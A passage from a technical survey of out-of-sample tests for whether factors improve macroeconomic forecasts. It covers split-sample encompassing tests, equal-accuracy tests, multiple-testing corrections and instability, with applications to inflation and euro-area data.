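For forecasts several periods ahead, $\phi^2$ must also include the covariances between the squared errors of overlapping forecasts. Pitarakis uses the Newey-West method, which gives less weight to longer lags and cannot produce a negative variance. The rest of the test is unchanged. The limiting distribution does not depend on the predictors, so the same critical values apply to slow-moving predictors such as inflation.

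### What the noise measures

Under the null, $A_2 - A_1$ is the difference between the late and early averages of $u^2$. With $m = 0.4$, the statistic is therefore a t-ratio that tests whether the forecast errors were larger in the last 60% of the evaluation period than in the first 40%, and it does not depend on the factor.

This is harmless if the error variance is the same throughout, as Pitarakis assumes. The theory allows temporary bursts of volatility but not a lasting change in the variance. Suppose the factor is useless, there are 336 independent one-step forecasts with normal errors, and the error variance is 20% higher in the last 60% of the period. The statistic will then average about 1.1, and a test at the 5% level will reject about 30% of the time. A fall in the error variance lowers the statistic, so the test can miss a useful factor.

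Economic data often show such changes in volatility. US output became much less volatile in the mid-1980s, and the pandemic produced very large forecast errors in 2020. A simple check is to repeat the test with $m = 0.6$, which reverses the sign of the multiplier on $A_2-A_1$. If both versions reject, a change in volatility is an unlikely explanation.

### Choosing the split

One of Pitarakis's simulations adds a single estimated factor to an autoregression, the case of most interest here. The table shows the results for a panel of 100 series and 250 periods, with the first quarter of the sample used for the initial estimates. The intended size is 10%, and the power figures are for a factor with a coefficient of 0.2.

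| | $m=0.30$ | $m=0.35$ | $m=0.40$ | $m=0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections, 1 step ahead | 12.0% | 11.7% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| False rejections, 12 steps ahead | 13.9% | 13.2% | 12.0% | 11.1% |
| Power, 1 step ahead | 48.0% | 60.0% | 73.6% | 87.9% |
| Power, 12 steps ahead | 34.2% | 39.7% | 48.0% | 59.1% |

Moving $m$ toward one half greatly raised power and brought the false rejection rate closer to 10%. In the simulations with an observed predictor, that rate ranged from 8.9% to 14.8% over all settings, and from 8.9% to 12.3% with $m = 0.45$. Power was also much higher for persistent predictors, but they had a larger variance in this design, so the same coefficient had a larger effect on the target.

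Margaritella and Stauskas (2024), in *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings*, examined the code for Pitarakis's simulation with an estimated factor. They found that the code estimated the factor only once instead of at every forecast date, so the simulation was less realistic than it looks.

None of these simulations goes beyond $m = 0.45$. Closer to one half, the test's behavior depends on how the forecaster computes $\hat\omega$. Margaritella and Stauskas estimate $\phi^2$ from the larger model's squared errors and multiply it by the known factor $(1-2m)^2/(4m(1-m))$. As $m$ approaches one half, this variance goes to zero, and the statistic becomes very large whenever $\bar c$ is positive. The 10% critical values for ENC-F are all positive, so a useless factor produces a positive $\bar c$ more than 10% of the time, and the normal approximation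 fails.

Pitarakis estimates the variance from the individual terms whose average is $d(m)$. At $m = 0.5$ these terms equal $e_1(e_1-e_2)$, so the statistic becomes ENC-T, which rejects too rarely with normal critical values. This may be why some of the simulated sizes at $m = 0.45$ are slightly below 10%. An implementation should subtract the mean of the terms separately in the early and late parts, because the two means differ even under the null. The published formula subtracts a single overall mean, which would make the variance estimate too large.

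The earlier example with 120 forecasts and an ENC-F of 2.38 shows how much the two calculations can differ. The table gives the contribution of $\bar c$ to the statistic, $\sqrt P\,\bar c/\hat\omega$, for jointly normal errors and before the noise is added.

| Variance estimate | $m=0.40$ | $m=0.45$ | $m=0.49$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known factor times $\hat\phi^2$ | 0.76 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| From the individual terms | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

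With the first calculation, a researcher could turn a clear non-rejection into an overwhelming rejection by moving $m$ from 0.40 to 0.49. The second is much less sensitive to $m$, although $m$ still affects how noisy the statistic is and where the sample is split. Pitarakis compares choosing $m$ to choosing a bandwidth for a variance estimate, which is also routine and involves judgment, but a bandwidth seldom affects the result this much. A forecaster should choose $m$ before seeing the forecasts and report the results for several values.

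### Power compared with ENC-F

In the same example, ENC-F rejected easily at the 5% level. With $m = 0.40$ and the known-factor variance, the split test would reject only if the noise exceeded about 0.89, which has a probability of 19%. With $m = 0.45$, the probability of rejection is 46%.

The gap widens in larger samples. The smallest coefficient that each test can reliably detect shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt T$ for ENC-F and $1/T^{1/4}$ for the split test. Detecting a coefficient half as large therefore requires four times as much data with ENC-F and sixteen times as much with the split test.

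Fat-tailed errors reduce the split test's power further, because they make the squared errors more variable. With Student's t errors with six degrees of freedom, $\phi$ is 58% larger and the contribution of $\bar c$ is 37% smaller than with normal errors of the same variance. This loss of power matters most for stock returns and other financial series.

For a one-month forecast with one added factor, ENC-F is the better choice because a published table gives the critical value. The split test is more attractive for forecasts 12 months ahead, where ENC-F needs a bootstrap, or when there are more added regressors than the tables cover. The split test's most restrictive assumption is that the error variance is constant.

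### Global inflation and national forecasts

Ciccarelli and Mojon found in 2010 that adding a measure of global inflation to an autoregression made forecasts of national inflation considerably more accurate. Pitarakis tested this for 23 countries with quarterly consumer prices from 1970 to 2023, forecasting inflation over the next year. The global factor was the simple average of the 23 inflation rates. The larger model included the factor's latest value and four lags, and Pitarakis used BIC to choose the number of lags of national inflation. The initial estimates used the first 25% of the sample.

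The global factor lowered the MSE in 16 countries. The relative MSE was 0.63 for Italy and 0.71 for the United Kingdom, but 1.22 for the United States and 1.74 for Japan. At the 5% level, the test rejected encompassing for 15 countries with $m = 0.40$ and for 19 with $m = 0.45$. The four additional countries were Austria, Denmark, Finland and Greece. The model with global inflation was slightly less accurate than the autoregression in all of these except Greece.

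For Denmark, the p-value dropped from 0.431 to less than 0.001, which corresponds to a rise in the statistic from about 0.2 to at least 3.3. If the difference between the late and early errors was about the same for both splits, the noise part must have been about −2.9 or lower with $m = 0.40$. A standard normal variable is that low only about once in 500 samples. A fall in the error variance would better explain the drop in the p-value, and would mean that the first test missed a real contribution from global inflation.

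Conversely, the inflation surge of 2021–2022 falls late in the sample and probably raised the statistics in many countries. The large reductions in MSE for Italy and the United Kingdom are good evidence for a global factor regardless of the test. For countries with a relative MSE close to one, the p-values alone are not convincing.

Margaritella and Stauskas repeated the exercise with principal components of the 23 inflation rates instead of their average. They forecast one quarter ahead and used only one lag of national inflation. With $m = 0.40$, the test rejected for eight countries. Of these, only Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland were also among Pitarakis's 15.

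The two sets of results differ in horizon, benchmark and factors, so it is hard to tell what caused the disagreement. The rule for choosing the number of components also usually selected the maximum of ten, which is a lot for 23 series and very different from a single composite. When Margaritella and Stauskas used a simple average instead, most countries had significant results. They found this suspicious and blamed outliers and highly correlated inflation rates. They trusted the principal components more, but fewer rejections alone do not show that a measure is better.

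### Principal components with weaker loadings

Pitarakis assumed that the predictors are observed. Margaritella and Stauskas proved that, for one-step forecasts, the statistic has the same normal limit when the forecaster re-estimates principal components at every date. They also allowed weak loadings, as long as $\alpha$, the measure of loading strength defined earlier, is above 0.5. If the factors differ in strength, $\alpha$ must be above 0.5 for the weakest one.

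The limit of 0.5 on $\alpha$ comes from the error in the estimated factor at the forecast dates. Part of the average squared error in the factor is of order $N^{1-2\alpha}$. With 100 series, $N^{1-2\alpha}$ is 0.01 for $\alpha = 1$, 0.1 for $\alpha = 0.75$ and about 0.4 for $\alpha = 0.6$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, this part of the error no longer shrinks as series are added.

The theorem also requires $\sqrt T/N^\alpha$ to go to zero. For the full FRED-MD panel, this ratio is 0.23 with strong loadings but about 0.96 with $\alpha = 0.7$, so the theory may be a poor guide if the loadings are that weak. In simulations with 800 series and 500 periods, the test still had satisfactory size with $\alpha = 0.51$. Weak loadings reduced its power, mostly when the factors had small coefficients. Power was only moderately lower with 100 series and 200 or 350 periods. Volatile errors caused slightly too many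 rejections. Margaritella and Stauskas recommend a Newey-West variance in that case, although their proof does not cover it.

They then forecast 14 US series one month ahead, using a FRED-MD panel of 117 series that ended in 2024. The benchmark had one lag, and the larger model added seven factors on average. With $m = 0.40$, the encompassing test rejected at the 5% level for nine of the 14 series, including industrial production, employment and consumer prices.

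They also ran three tests of equal accuracy that avoid the degeneracy by comparing the two models' MSEs over unequal stretches of the forecast period. At least one of the four tests was significant for 13 of the 14 series, which they took as overwhelming evidence for the factors.

The pattern of the results suggests another explanation, which is that changes in the size of the errors over time affect the test statistics. One of the accuracy tests compares the benchmark's MSE over the first 60% of the forecasts with the larger model's MSE over the first 80% to 100%. If errors grow over time, this statistic falls while the encompassing statistic with $m = 0.40$ rises, and the opposite happens if errors shrink.

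The accuracy test and the encompassing test never rejected for the same series. The accuracy test rejected for only two, the ten-year Treasury yield and the spread between the three-month Treasury bill and the federal funds rate. The encompassing test's p-values for these were 0.999 and 0.986. The encompassing test rejected for nine series, and the accuracy test's p-values for those ranged from 0.566 to 1.000.

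Changes in volatility would produce this pattern. Interest rates were most volatile around 1980, while the largest errors for employment and production came in 2020. The factors may still have helped, but these p-values are weak evidence that they did.

Margaritella and Stauskas suggest treating a rejection by both the encompassing test and at least one accuracy test as solid evidence that factors help. But with the settings they used, the other two accuracy tests compare the benchmark's errors over most or all of the period with the larger model's errors over the first 60% or 65%. Errors that grow over time therefore raise both these statistics and the encompassing statistic, so agreement between the tests adds little evidence that factors help.

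### Block averages and the euro area

Morico and Stauskas proved the corresponding result for block averages, again for one-step forecasts. Surplus averages raised the critical values in the earlier tests, but they have no effect here in large samples, whatever the relative size of $N$ and $T$. This is because the limiting distribution depends on the squared errors and not on the predictors. A forecaster can therefore include every block in the data set without knowing the number of factors.

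Surplus averages can still affect the statistic in samples of ordinary size. With 11 useless averages, 200 forecasts, an initial sample of 200, normal errors and the known-factor variance, the part of the statistic that comes from $\bar c$ has a standard deviation of about 0.7 for $m = 0.40$ and 1.4 for $m = 0.45$. The theory treats this part as zero, but the noise part has a standard deviation of only one. With many averages, $m$ should therefore stay further from one half.

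The result also covers slow-moving factors. Morico and Stauskas set the factor's autoregressive coefficient to $1 - c/T^{\tau}$, with $\tau$ below 0.5, so that it approaches one as $T$ grows. With 400 months, $c = 1$ and $\tau = 0.4$, the coefficient is about 0.91. The proof requires the idiosyncratic parts to be uncorrelated over time when factors are this persistent, but not when they are stationary. In the additional simulations, such correlation reduced power only slightly.

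Loadings may change at any point in the sample, including after the first forecast. Such a change acts like extra factors, so being able to add averages without raising the critical value is particularly useful. Morico and Stauskas report good size and power in simulations of these situations.

Morico and Stauskas applied the tests to EA-MD-QD, a data set for the euro area and its main member countries that Barigozzi and colleagues published in 2024. It has 118 series in 11 blocks, such as prices and money. They found that the block averages had substantial predictive power, especially when the sample included large disruptions such as the pandemic.

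The test allows for changing loadings, which helps in such a period, but not for changes in the error variance. If the pandemic falls in the late part of the evaluation, its large errors can raise the statistic even when the averages are useless. Repeating the encompassing test with $m$ above one half would help show how much of the euro-area evidence comes from the averages.

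## What a rejection does and does not establish

A rejection by ENC-F or the Clark-West test is evidence that the factor's true coefficient is not zero. But the forecaster usually wants to know whether adding the factor will lower the forecast error with the data at hand. It may not, even when the true coefficient is not zero, because the forecaster has to estimate that coefficient.

### How large the coefficient has to be

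For one-month forecasts, let $b$ be the factor's true coefficient, $v$ the part of the factor's variance that the target's own lags do not explain, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the target's unpredictable part. Leaving the factor out adds $b^2 v$ to the expected squared error. Including it adds about $\sigma^2/R$, the cost of estimating one more coefficient from $R$ months. The factor therefore helps only if

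$$b^2 v > \frac{\sigma^2}{R}.$$

With both variances equal to one and $R = 100$, $b$ has to be larger than about 0.1 in absolute value. A factor of that strength explains about 1% of the variance that the autoregression leaves unexplained. The threshold falls to 0.05 with 400 months and to 0.035 with all 807 months of FRED-MD.

Adding the factor neither improves nor worsens forecasts on average when its true coefficient equals one standard error of its estimate. A factor whose coefficient is 1.5 standard errors would improve forecasts on average, but a one-sided 5% t-test would fail to reject $b = 0$ in more than half of all samples. The hypothesis that $b = 0$ can also be false when the factor makes forecasts worse. With $b = 0.08$, the factor makes them worse with 100 months of data, breaks even at about 156 months and improves them after that.

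The threshold is higher when the factor is noisy. In the earlier panel with loadings of 0.5, estimating the factor from ten series raises the threshold by 14%, and estimating it from 100 series raises it by 1.5%. Overlapping forecasts raise it more. In the earlier 12-month example, overlap multiplied the variance of the estimated coefficient by 5.9, which would raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.24 times the standard deviation of the 12-month error.

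### Testing for equal accuracy in a finite sample

Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, turned this threshold into a null hypothesis. Instead of testing whether $b$ is zero, they test whether the two models should be equally accurate on average over the forecast period. With a rolling window of $R$ observations, this means $b^2 v = \sigma^2/R$. With an expanding window, the estimate improves as data accumulate, so the average threshold is lower:

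$$b^2 v = \frac{\sigma^2}{R}\cdot\frac{\ln(1+P/R)}{P/R}.$$

For $R = P = 100$ and variances of one, the threshold is 0.083 instead of 0.1.

The critical values come from a variant of the earlier bootstrap that keeps the predictors at their actual values. The forecaster adds the artificial errors to the fitted values of the larger model, rather than the benchmark's, after estimating the larger model with the factor's coefficient constrained to the break-even size. In the artificial data, the factor therefore improves the forecast just enough to offset the error from estimating its coefficient.

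The proof covers a single added coefficient at any forecast horizon, but it covers several only for one-step forecasts with a constant error variance. Entering only the latest value of one composite factor adds a single coefficient, so the first case applies, although the proof treats the factor as observed.

One of the simulations imitated quarterly inflation and the Chicago Fed's activity index, with $R = P = 80$ and an expanding window. The table shows how often three tests, each with an intended size of 10%, rejected their null hypotheses. A coefficient of 0.11 makes the two models equally accurate.

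| Test | $b=0$ | $b=0.11$ | $b=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE-F, critical values for a zero coefficient | 10.5% | 26.3% | 78.2% |
| Clark-West, normal critical values | 6.7% | 19.7% | 77.5% |
| MSE-F, critical values for equal accuracy | 2.0% | 10.2% | 59.3% |

In the middle column, the first two tests correctly detect a nonzero coefficient in 20% to 26% of samples, but adding the factor on that basis would not improve the forecast on average. With the other critical values, the rejection rate is close to the intended 10%, but the tests have less power when the factor does improve the forecast.

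Clark and McCracken applied both versions of MSE-F to US inflation excluding food and energy, with forecasts from 1985 to mid-2008. The benchmark used past changes in inflation. One larger model added the Chicago Fed's index, and the other also added relative food and import prices. The relative MSEs here are the reciprocals of the published ratios.

| Added predictors | Horizon | Relative MSE | p-value, zero coefficients | p-value, equal accuracy |
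|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity index | 1 quarter | 0.98 | 0.092 | 0.293 |
| Index, food and import prices | 1 quarter | 0.91 | 0.001 | 0.062 |
| Activity index | 4 quarters | 1.09 | 0.881 | 0.915 |
| Index, food and import prices | 4 quarters | 0.78 | 0.000 | 0.031 |

One quarter ahead, there is some evidence that the index's coefficient is nonzero but little evidence that it is large enough to improve the forecasts. Adding the two price series gives much stronger results. The bootstrap proof does not cover the last row, though, because that model adds three coefficients and its forecasts overlap.

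### Comparing methods instead of models

Giacomini and White (2006) instead treat estimation error as part of the forecast. Chen and Lai (2026) explain in *Self-Normalized Tests for Multistep Conditional Predictive Ability* that this approach compares forecasting methods rather than the models behind them. A method includes the estimation window, so a factor-augmented autoregression estimated on the latest 120 months is a different method from the same equation estimated on 240.

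The window length $R$ has to stay below a fixed maximum while the number of forecasts grows. This avoids the usual problem with nested models, whose forecasts converge when the added factor is useless. With a bounded window, the two forecasts still differ by an amount with a variance of about $\sigma^2/R$, however long the evaluation is. The difference in squared errors therefore keeps a positive variance, and its t-ratio is approximately normal in a long enough evaluation.

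The null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate at that window length. With a 100-month window and variances of one, it holds when $b$ is about 0.1 in absolute value. If the factor is useless, the autoregression is more accurate, so the null is false and a two-sided test can reject in favor of the autoregression. The result applies only to the window length tested, and the theory does not cover expanding windows.

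Giacomini and White's null can also be conditional, meaning that nothing known at the forecast date predicts which method will do better. To test this, the forecaster multiplies each difference in squared errors by variables known when making the forecast, and checks whether the products average zero. Suppose the factor lowers the expected squared error by 0.20 in recessions, which make up a fifth of the months, and raises it by 0.05 at other times. The average difference is zero, so an unconditional test has no difference to detect. Including a recession indicator would reveal the pattern, and the forecaster could then use the factor only in recessions. Conditional tests suit inflation forecasts because activity measures have improved them only in some periods.

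For overlapping forecasts, these tests also need an estimate of how the products move together over time, which is often poor in short samples. Chen and Lai avoid this estimate. With one conditioning variable, their statistic is

$$Q = \left(\frac{\text{sum of the products}}{\text{range of the running total of their deviations from the mean}}\right)^2.$$

The numerator and denominator scale with the same unknown variance, so it cancels. The statistic needs its own critical values. In simulations, the tests controlled size better than the usual versions, especially at long horizons.

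The normal approximation can be poor even for forecasts one step ahead. In Clark and McCracken's simulations with rolling windows and equally accurate models, a one-sided 10% test rejected only 2% to 9% of the time one quarter ahead. The rate moved further from 10% as the number of forecasts grew relative to the window, although that is when the theory should work best. Two-sided tests rejected 9% to 14% of the time. The approximation may be accurate only with a much longer evaluation period than quarterly data provide.

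### The case against testing out of sample

If the question is whether the factor's coefficient is zero, an out-of-sample test may be the wrong tool. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, proved that MSE-F for nested models is nearly the difference between two ordinary full-regression tests of the same coefficient, one on all the data and one on only the initial sample. For one factor, one-step forecasts and a constant error variance,

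$$\text{MSE-F} \approx t^2_{\text{all}} - t^2_{\text{initial}} - \ln(1+P/R),$$

where each $t$ is the factor's t-ratio in a least-squares regression. In simulated samples of 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides ranged from 0.93 to 0.98.

In the earlier example with 300 initial months and 120 forecasts, the factor's coefficient was about 0.22 in the initial sample and 0.09 in the forecast period. With an error variance of one, the t-ratio is 3.87 in the initial sample and 3.80 in the full sample. The full sample is strong evidence that the coefficient is not zero, yet the formula gives an MSE-F of about −0.9. (The earlier figure was −1.19 because that calculation did not update the coefficient.) MSE-F is negative because much of the evidence for the factor came before the first forecast, and MSE-F subtracts that evidence.

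The loss of power depends on where the forecasts begin. Hansen and Timmermann calculated that starting them after three quarters of the sample, instead of after one quarter, costs as much power as throwing away about 42% of the data. Their result also simplifies the critical values. If the factor is useless, MSE-F behaves in large samples like

$$\sqrt{\frac{P}{R+P}}\,(Z_1^2 - Z_2^2) - \ln(1+P/R),$$

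with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ independent standard normal variables. At $P/R = 0.4$ this gives a 5% critical value of about 1.37, close to the 1.298 that McCracken had obtained by simulating random walks.

Inoue and Kilian argued in 2004 that the greater power of full-sample tests could explain why these tests indicate predictability more often than out-of-sample tests do. On this view, an insignificant out-of-sample result is weak evidence that a significant full-sample result was spurious. Diebold wrote in 2015 that he and Mariano had designed their test to compare forecasts, and that full-sample methods are generally better for comparing models.

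**Protection against overfitting** is the most common reply. It holds for choices that the forecaster repeats at every date using only past data. In Clark and McCracken's lag-selection experiment, for example, the search distorted the full-sample test much more than the forecast-based ones. But out-of-sample results are open to data mining too, as Inoue and Kilian pointed out. A researcher can run 50 backtests and publish the best, or try several starting dates for the forecasts.

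Instability in the coefficient is a better reason to run a backtest. Suppose a factor has a t-ratio of 3 in the first half of the sample and a coefficient of exactly zero in the second half. The full-sample t-ratio is about 2.1, still significant at the 5% level. With $P = R$, however, the formula gives an MSE-F of $4.5 - 9 - 0.7 = -5.2$, a clear sign that the factor stopped improving the forecasts. A full-sample test for a change in the coefficient would address the same problem more directly and may have more power, but the backtest measures how much the change hurt the forecasts.

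Data revisions are a reason to prefer a backtest to a full-sample regression only if the backtest uses the figures available at each forecast date. Most of the factor studies described here used later, revised data, so their backtests have much the same problem as the regression. The equity-premium study showed that even the timing of data releases can matter a lot.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hansen and Timmermann accept that out-of-sample comparisons are useful for measuring how estimation error affects forecasts, which a test of $b = 0$ does not measure. A forecaster could therefore use the full sample to test whether $b$ is zero and a backtest to judge whether the factor is worth adding.

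### Reporting the best of many factors

If a researcher tests ten useless, independent composites at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Correlation among the composites lowers this figure, but the usual critical value is still wrong if the researcher reports only the best composite. The search over 255 factor combinations for the equity premium is an example.

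The remedy is the joint bootstrap described earlier, which compares the best statistic with the distribution of the best statistic among useless predictors. Clark and McCracken tested it in a design with 127 models competing against an autoregression. With $R = P = 80$ and an intended size of 10%, the joint tests detected a useful predictor with the following frequencies one step ahead:

| Statistic | Joint bootstrap for nested models | White's bootstrap |
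|---|---|---|
| ENC-F | 76% | – |
| MSE-F | 67% | 21% |
| ENC-T | 62% | – |
| MSE-T | 43% | 6% |

The other bootstrap, White's "reality check" (2000), resamples the forecast errors and is not generally valid when every competing model nests the benchmark. A researcher who uses it for factor-augmented autoregressions will usually miss a useful factor.

The joint bootstrap rejected a true null somewhat too often in a design based on stock returns, where many predictors change slowly and their shocks are correlated with returns. For one-step forecasts, ENC-T rejected the true null 12% to 14% of the time in that design, compared with 9% to 11% in the others.

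Clark and McCracken also used the method to forecast US GDP growth, adding 13 indicators one at a time to an autoregression. Building permits gave the best forecasts four quarters ahead. After accounting for the search across indicators, the p-value was 0.001 for MSE-F and 0.003 for ENC-F. But the t-type tests, which generally have less power, did not reject at the 10% level.

The correction is valid only if the list of candidates includes every composite, transformation and lag length the researcher tried, even those left out of the paper. The bootstrap keeps the predictors fixed across artificial targets. If a composite's weights were fitted to the target, as in partial least squares, the forecaster would have to recompute them for every artificial target, or the bootstrap would miss the overfitting in the weights.

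### When loadings or coefficients change

A rejection in a sample spanning several decades may reflect a relationship that no longer exists. In a factor model, the change can occur in the forecasting equation or in the loadings that link the predictors to the factor. Small, unrelated changes in the loadings do little harm, but a large change shared across predictors makes one factor look like two, one active only before the break and the other only after it. A composite built from just one component may then track the true factor in only one of the two periods.

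*Testing for Structural Stability of Factor Augmented Forecasting Models* (Corradi and Swanson, 2013) develops a joint test for changes in the factor loadings and the regression coefficients. The test compares two estimates of the covariance between the factors and the target. One is calculated over the full sample, and the other is the average of the covariances from a series of rolling windows. Both use factors estimated once from the full sample. If the loadings and coefficients are constant, the two estimates should differ only by sampling error. The test uses covariances rather than regression coefficients because a factor that appears only after a break is zero throughout the earlier windows, so least squares cannot estimate its coefficient there.

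Corradi and Swanson found widespread instability for about half of 11 US series, which included industrial production, employment and consumer prices. Their forecasting equations contained only factors, with no lags of the target, so the result, which they describe as a starting point, may not carry over to a factor-augmented autoregression. A rejection also does not identify the source of the instability, but the forecaster can look for it by testing the loadings alone. If the loadings appear stable, the forecasting coefficients are the likely source.

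The loadings and coefficients may also change at different times. *Unstable Diffusion Indexes* (Massacci, 2019) allows one break in each, estimates the factors separately on either side of the break in the loadings, and then tests for a break in the forecasting equation. The usual critical values for a break at an unknown date still apply. For US bond returns, the forecasting relationship with macroeconomic factors changed in the early 1980s and was then stable for most of the calm period that followed, though the results varied with the bond's maturity. An average over both periods would be a poor guide to how much the factor improves forecasts now.

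The forecaster can plot the running total of $c_t = e_1(e_1-e_2)$ to see whether one episode accounts for a rejection. A steady rise suggests a lasting relationship, while a few large jumps suggest that the result depends on a recession or an inflation surge.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large forecast errors can also make a rejection unreliable, as Frederiksen and colleagues found for series with infinite variance. The tail index measures this risk, because moments of an order above the index are infinite. A series with an index below 2 therefore has infinite variance. Squaring a series halves its index, so forecast errors with an index of 3 have finite variance, but their squares have an index of 1.5 and infinite variance. If the errors themselves have an index below 2, their MSE is infinite, and a longer evaluation does not help.

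The correction can change a practical conclusion. In an application to the risk of losses on emerging-market currencies, the standard test favored one volatility model over all nine rivals. When Frederiksen and colleagues used critical values from shorter stretches of the data, they found no significant evidence that simple rolling-window forecasts were worse than any of the more complex models.

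Their theory leaves out estimation error in the models' coefficients, so it does not supply corrected critical values for ENC-F. The theory should suit a fixed rolling window better, because estimation error is then part of the method and the two forecasts do not converge. For a target such as employment, a simpler check is to repeat the test without the few largest errors, such as those from 2020. If the result depends on those errors, it is weak evidence about ordinary months.

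### What a non-rejection means

Failing to reject is not evidence that the factor's coefficient is zero. A confidence interval shows which other values are consistent with the data. Suppose 100 months of data give an estimate of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.28. With variances of one, adding the factor would lower the MSE by about 6% if the coefficient were 0.28 and raise it by about 1% if the coefficient were zero, and the data are consistent with either value.

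The result also applies only to the composite tested. One factor did not improve Stock and Watson's output forecasts, but a second factor from the same panel improved them greatly. In Clark and McCracken's GDP comparison, five of the 13 indicators passed most of the individual tests one quarter ahead, so a forecaster who tried only one of the other eight might have wrongly dismissed the whole group.

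The answer could also change with the benchmark. A factor may add nothing to an autoregression with 12 lags because those lags already contain its information, but it might still help forecasters who have a short history of the target or receive its data late.

The evaluation period matters most when a factor improves forecasts only occasionally, as activity measures did with inflation. A longer sample would include more recessions and inflation surges, but the relationship would also be more likely to change within it.
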